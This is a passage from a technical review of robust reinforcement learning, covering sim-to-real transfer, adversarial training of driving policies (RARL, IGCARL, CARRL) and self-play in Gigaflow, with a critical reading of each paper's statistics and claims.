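The method therefore selects the worst runs, which need not come from the worst simulators. At the bend, if skids made up less than a tenth of the runs, the worst tenth would include every skid, even those from safe simulators. The policy would then go slow once b exceeded 1.3 percent instead of 7 percent. The difference between selecting runs and selecting simulators matters less when the same settings nearly always lead to the same result.

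Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on simulated robots and found that cautious training did not significantly reduce performance. Hoppers trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly, while one trained with ε = 0.1 on a range of masses did well at every mass tested. Another policy, trained with a fixed mass but varied friction, damping and inertia, also withstood a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass varied too.

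*Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede's master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reached a less favourable result. It compared EPOpt with ordinary training and with RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies disruptive forces. The task was to tilt a plate to bring a ball to the centre and keep it there. EPOpt produced the most cautious policy, which handled slippery and unstable balls well but could not complete the task when friction was strong. The RARL policy was more aggressive and had the opposite strengths. Training on only the worst tenth of runs generally produced a worse policy than training on all of them, and didn't even raise the average return of the worst tenth.

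Treede suspected that the random starting positions were the cause, because the worst runs might all have begun in the same difficult positions. Fixing the start improved the final return, but the average of the worst tenth still declined during training. Treede reported that all the policies transferred to the real robot, but compared them in simulation, with arbitrary nominal values, because the real ball and plate were not available to measure. The comparison is reasonable evidence that EPOpt can make a policy too cautious, but it can't establish which method works better on a real robot.

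### Widening, measuring and adapting

Training on a wider range of simulators is one of three ways to transfer a policy to the real machine. It fails if the range is so wide that the policy learns to be too cautious, or if the designer leaves an important factor out of the range, as the arm's results with a fixed delay show.

The second route is to measure the real system and correct the simulator, which engineers call *system identification*. Rajeswaran and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. After each run on the target system, they reweight the simulators:

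new probability of μ ∝ old probability of μ × probability of the observed run under μ

They then retrain the policy on the corrected distribution and repeat. They tested the method on a target Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values that the initial distribution favoured. It found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, whereas ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. But the target was also a simulation, so some choice of settings was certain to match it exactly. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) also adapts the randomization, using real-world experience.

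Correcting the simulator's settings will not help if the simulator leaves out whatever makes the real machine different. Rajeswaran and colleagues add that their method works poorly if the initial distribution gives the settings' true values a very low probability, and that it needs more computation as the number of settings grows. Measurements also go out of date as parts wear, so someone has to repeat them.

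The policy may also fail to produce the data that would correct it. Suppose an engineer at the bend thinks that p is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent. Fifteen fast passes without a skid would lower the probability of the higher value to below one in six, the point at which going fast becomes the better choice. But the policy starts out slow, and slow passes provide no information about skids at high speed, so someone has to risk driving fast to find out whether it is safe.

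The third route is to let the policy adapt from recent experience, as the recurrent network did with the puck. An earlier system by Yu and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues describe, used a separate module to estimate quantities such as mass and friction from recent states and actions, then gave these estimates to the policy as inputs. The designer of such a system has to decide in advance which quantities matter, while a recurrent network learns what to remember.

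Adaptation works well when evidence arrives quickly and mistakes do little harm. The first push reveals the puck's friction, and a bad push only wastes time. But a few seconds of driving aren't enough to estimate the skid rate at a bend, and the first strong evidence of a high rate may be a crash. A recurrent policy has also learned to adapt only to the kinds of movement that occurred in its training simulators, and it may respond wrongly to others.

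These routes can be combined. Peng and colleagues used a wide range together with adaptation, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used a wide range together with measurement. For a car, it makes sense to measure what stays the same, such as the wheelbase, and to randomize what changes from trip to trip, such as the weight of the passengers. Adaptation can then handle changes during the trip, if the car can detect them safely.

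### How to measure transfer

The most direct measure of the sim-to-real gap is a policy's score in the simulator minus its score on the real machine, with no further training on the machine. Some researchers instead divide the real score by the simulated one and call the result *performance retention*. Both measures require the same task and scoring in the simulator and on the machine.

The arm's success rates of 91 and 89 percent differ by only two percentage points, but they were measured under different conditions. The simulated episodes lasted 100 steps and the real ones 200, so the real arm had twice as long to reach the target. The simulated physics also changed between episodes, while the real physics stayed roughly the same. Even without these differences, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points.

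An error in the simulator does not always produce a gap in performance. Peng and colleagues sent the same commands to the simulated arm and the real one, and the joints moved in significantly different ways. The policy's success rate still hardly fell on the real arm.

A small gap doesn't make a policy good. Suppose the real merging car differs from the simulated one only in having a sensor that is wrong 5 percent of the time. G's mean return drops from 8.8 to 7.52, while W's stays at 4, so W has no gap but is still the worse policy. Retention has the further weakness of depending on where the reward scale starts. G retains 85 percent of its return, but if the designer added 100 to every reward, it would retain 99 percent without driving any differently. Success rates avoid this problem because a rate of zero always means that no attempt succeeded.

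Real trials are slow and can damage the machine, so researchers usually run only a few. The unrandomized arm policy failed all ten of its trials, and the paper gives its success rate as 0 with a margin of 0. But a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten trials about once in 18 sets, so the true rate could easily be well above zero. Likewise, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

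### A driving policy on a real van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved driving policies from the CARLA driving simulator to a full-size electric van. (This is Zilin Huang, not the Huang whose team attacked the Atari policies.) The original policies relied on a perfect overhead map of the surrounding traffic, which no real camera can supply. Their steering and throttle commands also suited only the simulated car. The team changed the policies' inputs and outputs so that they would mean the same thing in the simulator and the van, rather than randomizing the simulator.

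The first component turns the image from one front camera into an overhead map. A ready-made network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a geometric calculation projects the labels onto a square of 20 by 20 metres, assuming that the ground is flat. The second component replaces direct control commands with a desired speed and a desired curvature κ. A vehicle with wheelbase L must turn its front wheels by

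steering angle = arctan(L × κ)

A turn with a radius of 10 metres has a curvature κ of 0.1 per metre. The simulated car, with a wheelbase of 2.875 metres, needs a steering angle of 16 degrees for this turn, and the van, with a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, needs 20 degrees. The policy gives the same output for both vehicles. An ordinary feedback controller adjusts the throttle and brake to reach the desired speed.

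Training had two phases, because changing the inputs and outputs together had made learning unstable. The first phase trained the policy with the new outputs and the perfect map for about a million steps. The second trained it for another 500,000 steps with maps made from the simulated camera's images. The policy had no training on real roads. The final component runs everything on the van 20 times a second, along a route recorded in advance. It includes a safety layer that limits the speed to 15 km/h and brakes after a fault. Measuring the camera, the wheelbase and the response of the controls took about 30 minutes.

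The team presents a theorem that bounds how much reward the policy can lose on the van. The bound has one term for errors in labelling the image, one for errors in control, and one for the remaining difference δ between simulated and real maps. The last term is 2δ/(1−γ)² times the largest reward. At the discount factor used in training, 0.98, this equals 5,000δ times the largest reward, but no two discounted returns can differ by more than 100 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if δ is below 0.02. At that value, even the best classifier could tell a real map from a simulated one only 51 percent of the time. Real and simulated camera images are unlikely to produce such similar maps, so the trials are much better evidence than the theorem.

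Two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, drove the van. During training, a *vision-language model*, which relates images to text, helped compute the rewards for both. Only DriveVLM-RL's reward included an additional assessment of hazards over several video frames. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
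| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, a safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's trials and 16 of VLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL's 18 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 68 to 99 percent, and its 15 in 20 with a rate of 51 to 91 percent. These ranges assume that the trials were independent, but all of them used one van on two streets on 23 December 2025. Huang and colleagues (2026) call the results a proof of concept and acknowledge that the difference in the first task could be due to chance.

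The difference at the stop sign is too large for that. The team attributes it to the richer reward, since both policies used the same components on the van. But the team tested only one policy trained with each reward, so the trials can't separate the effect of the reward from chance variation between training runs. Separating them would require training several policies with each reward, not just running more trials with the same two.

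The van trials don't measure the size of the gap either. In CARLA, the adapted DriveVLM-RL policy succeeded on only 27 percent of test routes, far below its rates on the van, because the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. The team reports that DriveVLM-RL retained about 47 percent of its original success rate, but it measured both the original and adapted rates in the simulator. Adaptation also had only a small advantage over the simplest alternative, giving camera maps to the original policy without any adaptation, which had a success rate of 20 percent. The team describes the improvement to 27 percent as a relative gain of 35 percent, but over 30 test episodes it amounts to 8 successes instead of 6.

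In simulated towns not used in training, the success rate was between 0 and 10 percent with or without the new components. Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that their method handles differences in sensors and vehicles but not unfamiliar roads. The streets the van drove on were laid out like the training roads, so "zero-shot" here means a new vehicle and a new camera on a familiar kind of road.

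### Fewer collisions on shorter drives

The team also adapted a third policy, ChatScene-SAC, which had a hand-written reward and never drove the van. Its collision rate in simulation fell from 0.85 to 0.33, but Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the fall to shorter and more cautious episodes rather than greater skill at avoiding danger.

The next table compares each original policy with its fully adapted version at the end of training. The last column is the collision rate divided by the average distance.

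| Policy | Collision rate | Average distance | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 0.85 → 0.33 | 320 m → 72 m | 2.7 → 4.6 |
| VLM-RL | 0.46 → 0.40 | 237 m → 101 m | 1.9 → 4.0 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.27 → 0.30 | 236 m → 86 m | 1.1 → 3.5 |

The paper's own figures for collisions per kilometre are higher, rising from 11.3 to 25.7 for ChatScene-SAC. They are probably averages of each episode's ratio, which would give a lot of weight to crashes within the first few metres. By either calculation, all three policies collided more often per kilometre after adaptation.

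The adapted policies avoided collisions mainly by driving a shorter distance per episode, rather than by braking earlier or keeping a greater distance, which can make a policy safer per kilometre. In the separate test of ChatScene-SAC, 12 of the 30 episodes ended in a collision and another 12 ended when the car ran a red light, which left it no further opportunity to hit anything. DriveVLM-RL had about as many collisions per episode after adaptation as before, but three times as many per kilometre.

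## Driving policies under random and hostile disturbance

Most of the experiments so far trained a policy for only one kind of robustness. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, combined several by training a simulated racing car against an adversary and penalizing variance. They hoped that sim-to-real techniques would later transfer such policies to real vehicles.

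### A racing car with two drivers

The agent drove a car on one track, the Michigan Speedway in the racing simulator TORCS. It took the last four camera images as input and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed control. The agent drove for ten steps, then the adversary drove for one, choosing from the same nine actions. In RARL, which this method extends, the two act simultaneously. This alternation resembles the probabilistic criterion of Tessler and colleagues with α at about 0.09, except that the adversary's turns come at fixed intervals. When the adversary joined at the start of training, the agent never earned any reward, so the team let the agent drive alone for the first 550,000 steps.

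Both players estimate the value of each action with an ensemble of ten. The ten are "heads" on one network, which share the layers that process the image and differ only in the final ones. Each learns from a different random sample of the car's experience. Both players then adjust the value Q of an action by the variance of the ten estimates:

agent's score = Q − 0.1 × variance

adversary's score = Q + 0.1 × variance

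The car's losses raise the adversary's Q, so the adversary favors actions that are harmful, uncertain or both. The variance penalty is small. Suppose nine heads value an action at 1 and the tenth, which predicts a crash, values it at −1.5. The tenth head lowers the average by 0.25, to 0.75. The variance is about 0.56, so the penalty, a tenth of that, subtracts only another 0.056.

The reward at each step is

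0.025 × v × (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w)

where v is the speed, α the angle between the car's motion and the road, p the distance from the centre of the road and w the road's width. If the car is stuck or damaged, it gets −2.5 instead. Good driving therefore earns a little at every step and a crash costs a lot at once.

In the tests, the car picks the action with the highest average over the ten heads and ignores their variance. The learning targets contain no variance term either. So the trained car is not risk-averse, and the risk term can only have helped by changing what the car experienced in training.

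### Two tests, two rankings

Pan and colleagues compared six versions of the car under three conditions: no disturbance, one random action after every ten of the car's own, and one action chosen by a trained adversary after every ten. The table gives the average crash reward per episode, where zero means no crashes.

| Training | No disturbance | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
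| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, risk term (full method) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each crash carries a penalty of −2.5, so plain DQN's −4.0 corresponds to 1.6 crash penalties per episode, and the full method's −0.1 corresponds to one every 25 episodes. The adversary harmed every car but the last more than random actions did. A single wrong action rarely puts a car into the wall, and random actions tend to cancel out, but the adversary steered the same way every time it acted.

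The cars in the fourth and fifth rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. The car trained on random disturbance with the risk term does slightly better than the car trained against an adversary without that term when the disturbance is random (−0.4 against −0.5), but much worse when the disturbance is adversarial (−2.0 against −1.0). An engineer who ran only the random test would therefore choose the car that crashes twice as often under adversarial disturbance.

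The two cars differ in the risk term as well as in the disturbance they were trained on, so comparing them doesn't show that random training is better preparation for random disturbance. Among cars that agree on the risk term, those trained against an adversary had smaller crash penalties under random tests (−0.5 against −1.0 without the term, −0.1 against −0.4 with it). With random training, the risk term more than halved the crash penalty under random tests but hardly changed it under attack, from −2.1 to −2.0. The adversarial rows can't isolate the term's effect on the car, because the term also changed the adversary.

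The evidence for the random half of the reversal is also weak. The table gives no measure of spread, and the paper labels its figures "average best" values, which suggests that they come from the best moments of training. A difference of 0.1 is one crash in 25 episodes. If each episode contains at most one crash, that difference would reach two standard errors only with roughly 740 test episodes per car, while the adversarial half would need about ten per car. These estimates don't include variation between training runs.

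The full method's −0.1 under attack has a different weakness, because the adversary in the test had the same powers and timetable as the one in training. The paper reports no test against a new adversary, such as the one that defeated RAP. Variance across the ten heads is also a poor proxy for crash risk, because the heads share their image processing and may well agree when they all miss a hazard.

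Pan and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a car that another car suddenly hits, but their adversary interferes with the car's own controls. The closest equivalent on a real road would be a fault that briefly takes over the steering. The results come only from simulation. They support a modest claim about such faults on one track but provide no evidence about false sensor readings.

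### Adversaries with constraints

Later driving studies mostly had the adversary disturb the observations instead of the controls, and added *constraints*, limits that the policy must stay within while it maximises its return. The designer fixed the weight κ of the 2020 penalty on changes of action. In a constrained method, the designer sets a limit instead, and training raises the weight while the policy exceeds that limit and lowers it otherwise.

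Xiangkun He and co-authors developed this approach for motorway driving. *Robust decision making for autonomous vehicles at highway on-ramps* (He, Lou and colleagues) applies constrained adversarial training to the task in the merging example, disturbing both the environment and the observations. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits how much the worst false observation can change the policy's choice of lane.

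A policy can still crash even if a limit on changes of action keeps it consistent. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) therefore combines an adversary with a *safety mask*. The adversary disturbs the observations and the dynamics. The mask computes a minimum safe distance from the speeds and braking abilities of two vehicles, and sets the probability of any action that looks unsafe to zero. For example, the policy can't accelerate if the car in front is too close. The team reports far fewer collisions in simulation, and says that experiments with a real autonomous vehicle confirm that the method is effective.

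The paper describes the mask as guaranteeing collision safety, which is too strong. Under its published rules, the mask forbids accelerating when a car is too close in front, braking when one is too close behind, and changing lanes when cars are alongside. A car surrounded on all sides can then only keep its speed and lane, even if the vehicle ahead is slower. The mask also uses the state before the adversary alters it, and a real car has no access to that unaltered state.

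### A left turn under constant attack

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (October 2025) object to another feature of this line of work, the use of an adversary whose reward is the negative of the agent's. The task for their method, IGCARL, is a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policy receives the car's speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of the six nearest vehicles, and controls only the car's acceleration. The reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of the 15 m/s maximum, minus 1 for a collision.

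With that reward, an adversary that only minimizes the agent's reward has little reason to cause crashes. A car that averages 13 m/s earns about 0.87 per step. If it crashes at step 15 of 30 and the episode ends there, its total is about 12, compared with 0 if the adversary makes it stand still throughout. The adversary therefore does better by stopping the car than by crashing it. Fan and colleagues instead reward the adversary only for collisions, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

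The attack follows the state-adversarial model. At every step the adversary chooses a target acceleration for the car, then searches for a false observation that brings the car's action as close to this target as possible. It may change each number in the observation by at most the budget ε. Like the learned adversary of 2021, it can set up a crash several steps ahead.

The car trains against this adversary under two constraints. The first requires that its actions on true observations have a low risk of collision, according to the adversary's value estimates. The second limits the difference between its actions on true and false observations.

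The baselines are three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3), two methods designed for safety but not to withstand attacks (SAC_Lag and FNI), and DARRL, an earlier driving method that trains against worst-case observations. The table gives the percentage of turns completed, then the percentage that ended in a collision, over 200 test episodes.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
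|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 41.3 / 58.7 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 |
| SAC | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.6 | 35.4 / 64.6 | 6.5 / 93.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 57.0 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 45.2 | 5.3 / 76.5 |
| SAC_Lag | 100 / 0 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 16.8 / 83.2 | 4.8 / 92.3 |
| FNI | 100 / 0 | 90.4 / 9.6 | 50.2 / 49.8 | 7.0 / 93.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 / 1.5 | 97.4 / 2.5 | 57.2 / 42.8 | 68.2 / 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 100 / 0 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 74.5 / 25.5 | 87.2 / 12.8 |

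The methods differ clearly at the two larger attack budgets, 0.03 and 0.05, where IGCARL did best. At 0.05, four policies that never failed without an attack crashed in more than nine out of ten turns. The paper's headline gain of "at least 27.9%" is relative, and the difference from DARRL at 0.05 is 19 percentage points. At 0.01, three baselines did slightly better than IGCARL.

Oddly, IGCARL also had a higher success rate at a budget of 0.05 (87.2 percent) than at 0.03 (74.5 percent). Every false observation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so the strongest adversary at 0.05 must do at least as much harm as the strongest at 0.03. If the team tested the same policy at both budgets, its worst-case success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5 percent, and the adversary used at 0.05 had not found the strongest attack. If they trained a separate policy for each budget,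 the two figures are compatible, but neither policy's result carries over to the other budget.

### Noise, slopes and heavier traffic

Fan and colleagues also tested the policies with random noise to simulate sensor errors. They drew false observations at random from a sphere of radius 0.05 around the true one and measured how much the policies' actions changed. IGCARL's actions changed by at most 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. Fan and colleagues conclude that the robustness DARRL gained from training against attacks does not transfer well to random noise.

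The evidence for this is limited because the test measured changes in action, not collisions. If the actions run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.2 is about 1.5 m/s² of unwanted acceleration or braking, which a passenger would notice but need not cause an accident. Fan and colleagues describe the likely result as an unpleasant ride. The noise was also much smaller than the attack, although both had a limit of 0.05. For the noise, this limit applied to the observation as a whole, so each of its two dozen or so numbers typically moved by about 0.01, whereas the attack could move every number by 0.05.

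Lin, Nie and Hou (2025) combine random and hostile disturbance in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments*. They cite noisy sensors as their reason for training cars by adversarial learning.

Another test measured how much the policies' actions change when the observation changes slightly. TD3's actions changed the least among the baselines, yet it completed only about 5 percent of turns under the strongest attack. This is partly because TD3 drove poorly to begin with, crashing in 22 percent of turns without any attack. If a policy already drives close to a collision, even a small change in its actions can cause one.

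To test conditions outside training, the team kept the same junction and changed only the traffic density. IGCARL still outperformed DARRL, with a lead of about 10 percentage points at a budget of 0.05. In the denser traffic, FNI's success rate fell from around 80 percent to below 10 percent as the attack grew stronger.

### Five attacks in thirty steps

Three months later, the same group argued in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) that constant attack is the wrong threat model because danger on the road is concentrated in a few critical moments. Their method, CARRL, uses nearly the same left-turn scenario, but the adversary may alter the observation in at most 5 of the 30 steps and must learn when to attack. The adversary receives the true observation, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks it has left.

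At most a sixth of the steps in a full episode are attacked, so the car has few examples of attacks to learn from. CARRL stores these steps separately and draws half of every training batch from them. It also applies a constraint on changes of action, similar to IGCARL's, only to the attacked steps.

The next table again gives completed turns and collisions in percent for CARRL and three of the six baselines. The last column gives the average speed without an attack.

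| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 17.8 / 82.2 | 12.7 / 87.3 | 10.0 / 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC_Lag | 96.3 / 3.7 | 68.0 / 31.8 | 48.2 / 50.5 | 38.7 / 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 81.7 / 18.3 | 48.2 / 51.8 | 42.2 / 57.8 | 34.8 / 65.2 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100 / 0 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 95.6 / 4.4 | 61.3 / 38.7 | 10.98 |

Five well-timed attacks make PPO crash in more than 80 percent of turns. CARRL crashes in fewer than 5 percent up to a budget of 0.05, but its collision rate rises almost ninefold between 0.05 and 0.07. Anyone relying on the results at the first two budgets would need to be sure that real errors stay below that point.

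CARRL also drives about 15 percent more slowly than PPO, which Wei and colleagues consider acceptable for a more cautious policy. A slower car has more time to react, and none of the baselines drove at CARRL's speed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of driving slowly.

Another test let the adversary attack at every step and compared CARRL with a version of it that had trained against such constant attacks. CARRL's collision rate was lower by 26.83 percent and its success rate by 6.5 percent. If these are percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons of collision rates, the share of episodes in which the car neither crossed the junction nor collided was about 33 points higher for CARRL. Much of its advantage would then come from cars that never finished the turn, much as the policies adapted for the van collided less per episode because they drove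 shorter distances.

CARRL performed well at traffic densities other than the one it was trained on. In lighter traffic, it beat the best baseline by 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points. In heavier traffic, it completed nearly every turn at a budget of 0.03 and more than half at 0.07, where most baselines failed almost completely.

Wei and colleagues also treat consistency between training runs as a kind of robustness, and report that CARRL's success rates vary by less than 0.6 points. That is implausibly consistent for independent tests. A single unchanged policy with a true success rate of 61 percent would vary by about 2 points between sets of 500 episodes by chance alone. The runs may have shared the same test traffic. The figures also don't fit the stated design of five runs with 500 episodes each. An average over those runs would be a multiple of 0.04 percent, and the reported 61.33 percent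 is not, though it would fit three runs of 200 episodes.

The baselines' results also differ between the two papers. DARRL completed 98.5 percent of undisturbed turns in the first paper and 81.7 percent in the second, while SAC completed 100 percent and 89.2 percent. The simulator, the manoeuvre and the default traffic density were the same, though the models that steered the surrounding cars may not have been. A margin over DARRL therefore depends partly on how well each paper's copy of DARRL learned. The second paper cites IGCARL but doesn't include it among the baselines, so there is no direct comparison of the group's two methods.

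### From the junction to the road

A manufacturer citing these results for IGCARL could claim only that, at one kind of simulated junction, the car completed 87 percent of its turns while a particular adversary altered its list of nearby vehicles at every step. For CARRL, it could claim 96 percent against an adversary limited to five steps. Both claims concern cars that choose only their speed. Even the perfect scores without an attack, 200 successes in 200 attempts, are compatible at the 95 percent level with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent.

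The manufacturer would also have to convert the budget into physical units. Wei and colleagues include vehicles up to 200 metres away. If the program scales that range to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets the adversary shift a vehicle's observed position by up to 10 metres, which would be a gross error for a working sensor. If the program works in metres, the same budget allows a shift of up to 5 centimetres, which would be smaller than many ordinary sensor errors.

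Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, drove an Audi Q8 through three junctions while three networks predicted its path from live sensor data. Two had learned by copying recorded drives, and the third by a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer the reward behind a human driver's behaviour. Without an attack, the average error was under 8 centimetres for all three. A single-step attack moved the end of the predicted path by about 2 to 3 metres, and a repeated one by 5 to 8 metres. No network was consistently more robust than the others.

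The attack could change each of the 97 numbers in the input by 0.05, whatever its unit. For the distance to another car, that is 5 centimetres. For the curvature of the lane, measured per metre, it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. An 8-metre error is less surprising if the network's input showed such a bend. Mohan and colleagues leave attacks on separate groups of inputs to future work.

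The predictions also never steered the Audi. If they had, the network would have made each new prediction from a new position, and might have corrected earlier errors or added to them. Testing this would require letting the attacked network drive the car.

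## Driving policies trained by self-play

The policies in the previous section mostly trained against adversaries with powers and budgets that a researcher had fixed in advance. In *self-play*, the difficulty can come from ordinary traffic. One learning policy controls all the drivers in the simulator, so the other cars improve as the policy does and nobody has to script them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy this way in the Gigaflow simulator (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They call the policy robust because it drives very long distances in simulation without an incident and scores well on benchmarks it did not train for. This definition involves no adversary, uncertainty set or perturbation budget.

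### One network for all the traffic

Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, ranging in size from pedestrians to trucks, and a single neural network controls them all. A road user earns 1 point for each waypoint it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly.

The drivers behave differently because the program draws a new set of reward weights for each one. The penalty for a collision at speed v is c + 0.1v, where c is between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most reckless driver loses 1 point for a crash, as much as it gains for reaching one waypoint, while the most careful driver loses 4. Some drivers readily run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights and goals of the driver it is controlling, but not those of the others, so it has to learn to deal with unpredictable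 neighbours.

The program also randomizes the vehicles' lengths, from 0.8 to 7 metres, and their response to throttle and steering, from 80 to 125 percent of normal. Random noise affects both the observed state and the vehicles' movement. Up to 5 percent of the drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and some are missing.

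The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving was uneventful, so the program discarded the roughly 80 percent of steps in which the action had turned out about as well as expected, and learned from the rest. In a shorter experiment, a version without this filter levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

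### Who was at fault

The team tested a single trained policy on three benchmarks. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use 8- to 14-second scenes from recordings of real traffic, in which simple rule-based programs drive the other cars. The policy beat the best earlier results on all three, although developers had trained or tuned each earlier system for one particular benchmark. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the previous best. CARLA was the closest of the three to the training conditions, because the training maps were stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's own.

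The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and assigned it a cause. The Waymax counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Cause, according to the team | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty starting position or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
| Behaviour of other road users | 6 | 104 |
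| At fault and avoidable by the policy | 0 | 5 |

On Waymax, the policy therefore had one avoidable, at-fault collision in about 8,800 scenarios. If all 187 collisions count, the rate is one in 236. The policy's developers judged fault themselves, and their judgement changes the result by a factor of 37. They published videos of the collisions, so other people can check their verdicts, but the paper gives no written rule for deciding fault.

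Waymax's figures give the team some support. By the same measure, the recorded human drivers collided in 0.61 percent of scenarios and the policy in 0.43 percent. Hardly any of those drivers can have actually crashed, so many of the apparent collisions are probably errors in the recorded positions or sizes of road users.

The nuPlan figures are less favourable. The policy scored 98.4 out of 100 on nuPlan's automatic test of fault. Even if the policy had caused all 15 collisions, they would have lowered a perfect score only to 98.7. The published score probably averages several runs, but for it to be this low, the test must have counted most of the collisions as the policy's fault, whereas the team counted none. The test could be wrong, for instance when a car suddenly appears inside another one. An independent reviewer could settle the matter by applying a published rule.

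Counting only at-fault collisions is also a lenient way to judge this policy, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set out to train a defensive driver that would stay safe even when others drove erratically or didn't cooperate. Two of the nuPlan collisions happened because another car ran a red light. If a better driver could have avoided them, they count as failures by that aim, even though the other car was at fault.

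### Three million kilometres among copies

In a separate test inside Gigaflow, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. An incident was any collision or any departure from the road. For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The simulated count is stricter than the police figure because many minor collisions are never reported to the police. But the test conditions were much easier than those in training.

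| Setting | Training | Long-distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision weight c | 0 to 3, drawn for each driver | 3 for every driver |
| Noise in the vehicles' movement | Yes | None |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, some missing | CARLA's standard system |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Road users in each world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |

The team also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side in the drivers' observations, which added a safety margin. The average speed, calculated from the distance and time, was about 20 km/h.

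The most important condition is that all 50 drivers were copies of the same policy, and all were set to drive cautiously. Copies can avoid each other by following a habit that nobody else shares. For example, when two cars reach a merge together, the car on the left might always give way. Either this habit or its opposite prevents crashes there if every driver shares it. But if a tenth of the drivers have the opposite habit, the two cars have different habits in 18 percent of meetings. In half of these both cars go, and in the other half both wait, and neither problem would appear in a test among copies.

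Gigaflow's varied driving styles may prevent some of these private habits, but a single network produces all the styles, so they could still share habits. The benchmarks are better evidence on this point because other programs drive the surrounding cars. The Waymax scenarios add up to about 98 hours of driving, so the 187 collisions amount to about one every half hour, and the five that the team attributes to the policy amount to about one every 20 hours. Even 20 hours is nearly 8,000 times shorter than 17.5 years, though neither figure is an estimate for real roads, since the scenes are short and many of the collisions may be artefacts.

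The long-distance test shows that a population of identical, careful drivers can share a town almost without accidents. This is valuable for simulating traffic, one of the team's proposed uses. The test does not show how far one of these drivers would get among drivers that behave differently.

### An attempt to build on the method

Three researchers at the University of Tartu want to use self-play to train a policy for a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) reports their progress. They trained two types of network, Deep Sets and a Transformer, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each network had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The Deep Sets policy trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57 years.

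On the CARLA Leaderboard routes, their driving scores were 30 and 29, while Gigaflow scored 93. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. The next table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow on three sets of routes. The collision columns give CARLA's figure for collisions with other vehicles (lower is better).

| Routes | Score, Transformer | Score, Gigaflow | Collisions, Transformer | Collisions, Gigaflow |
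|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 29 | 93 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
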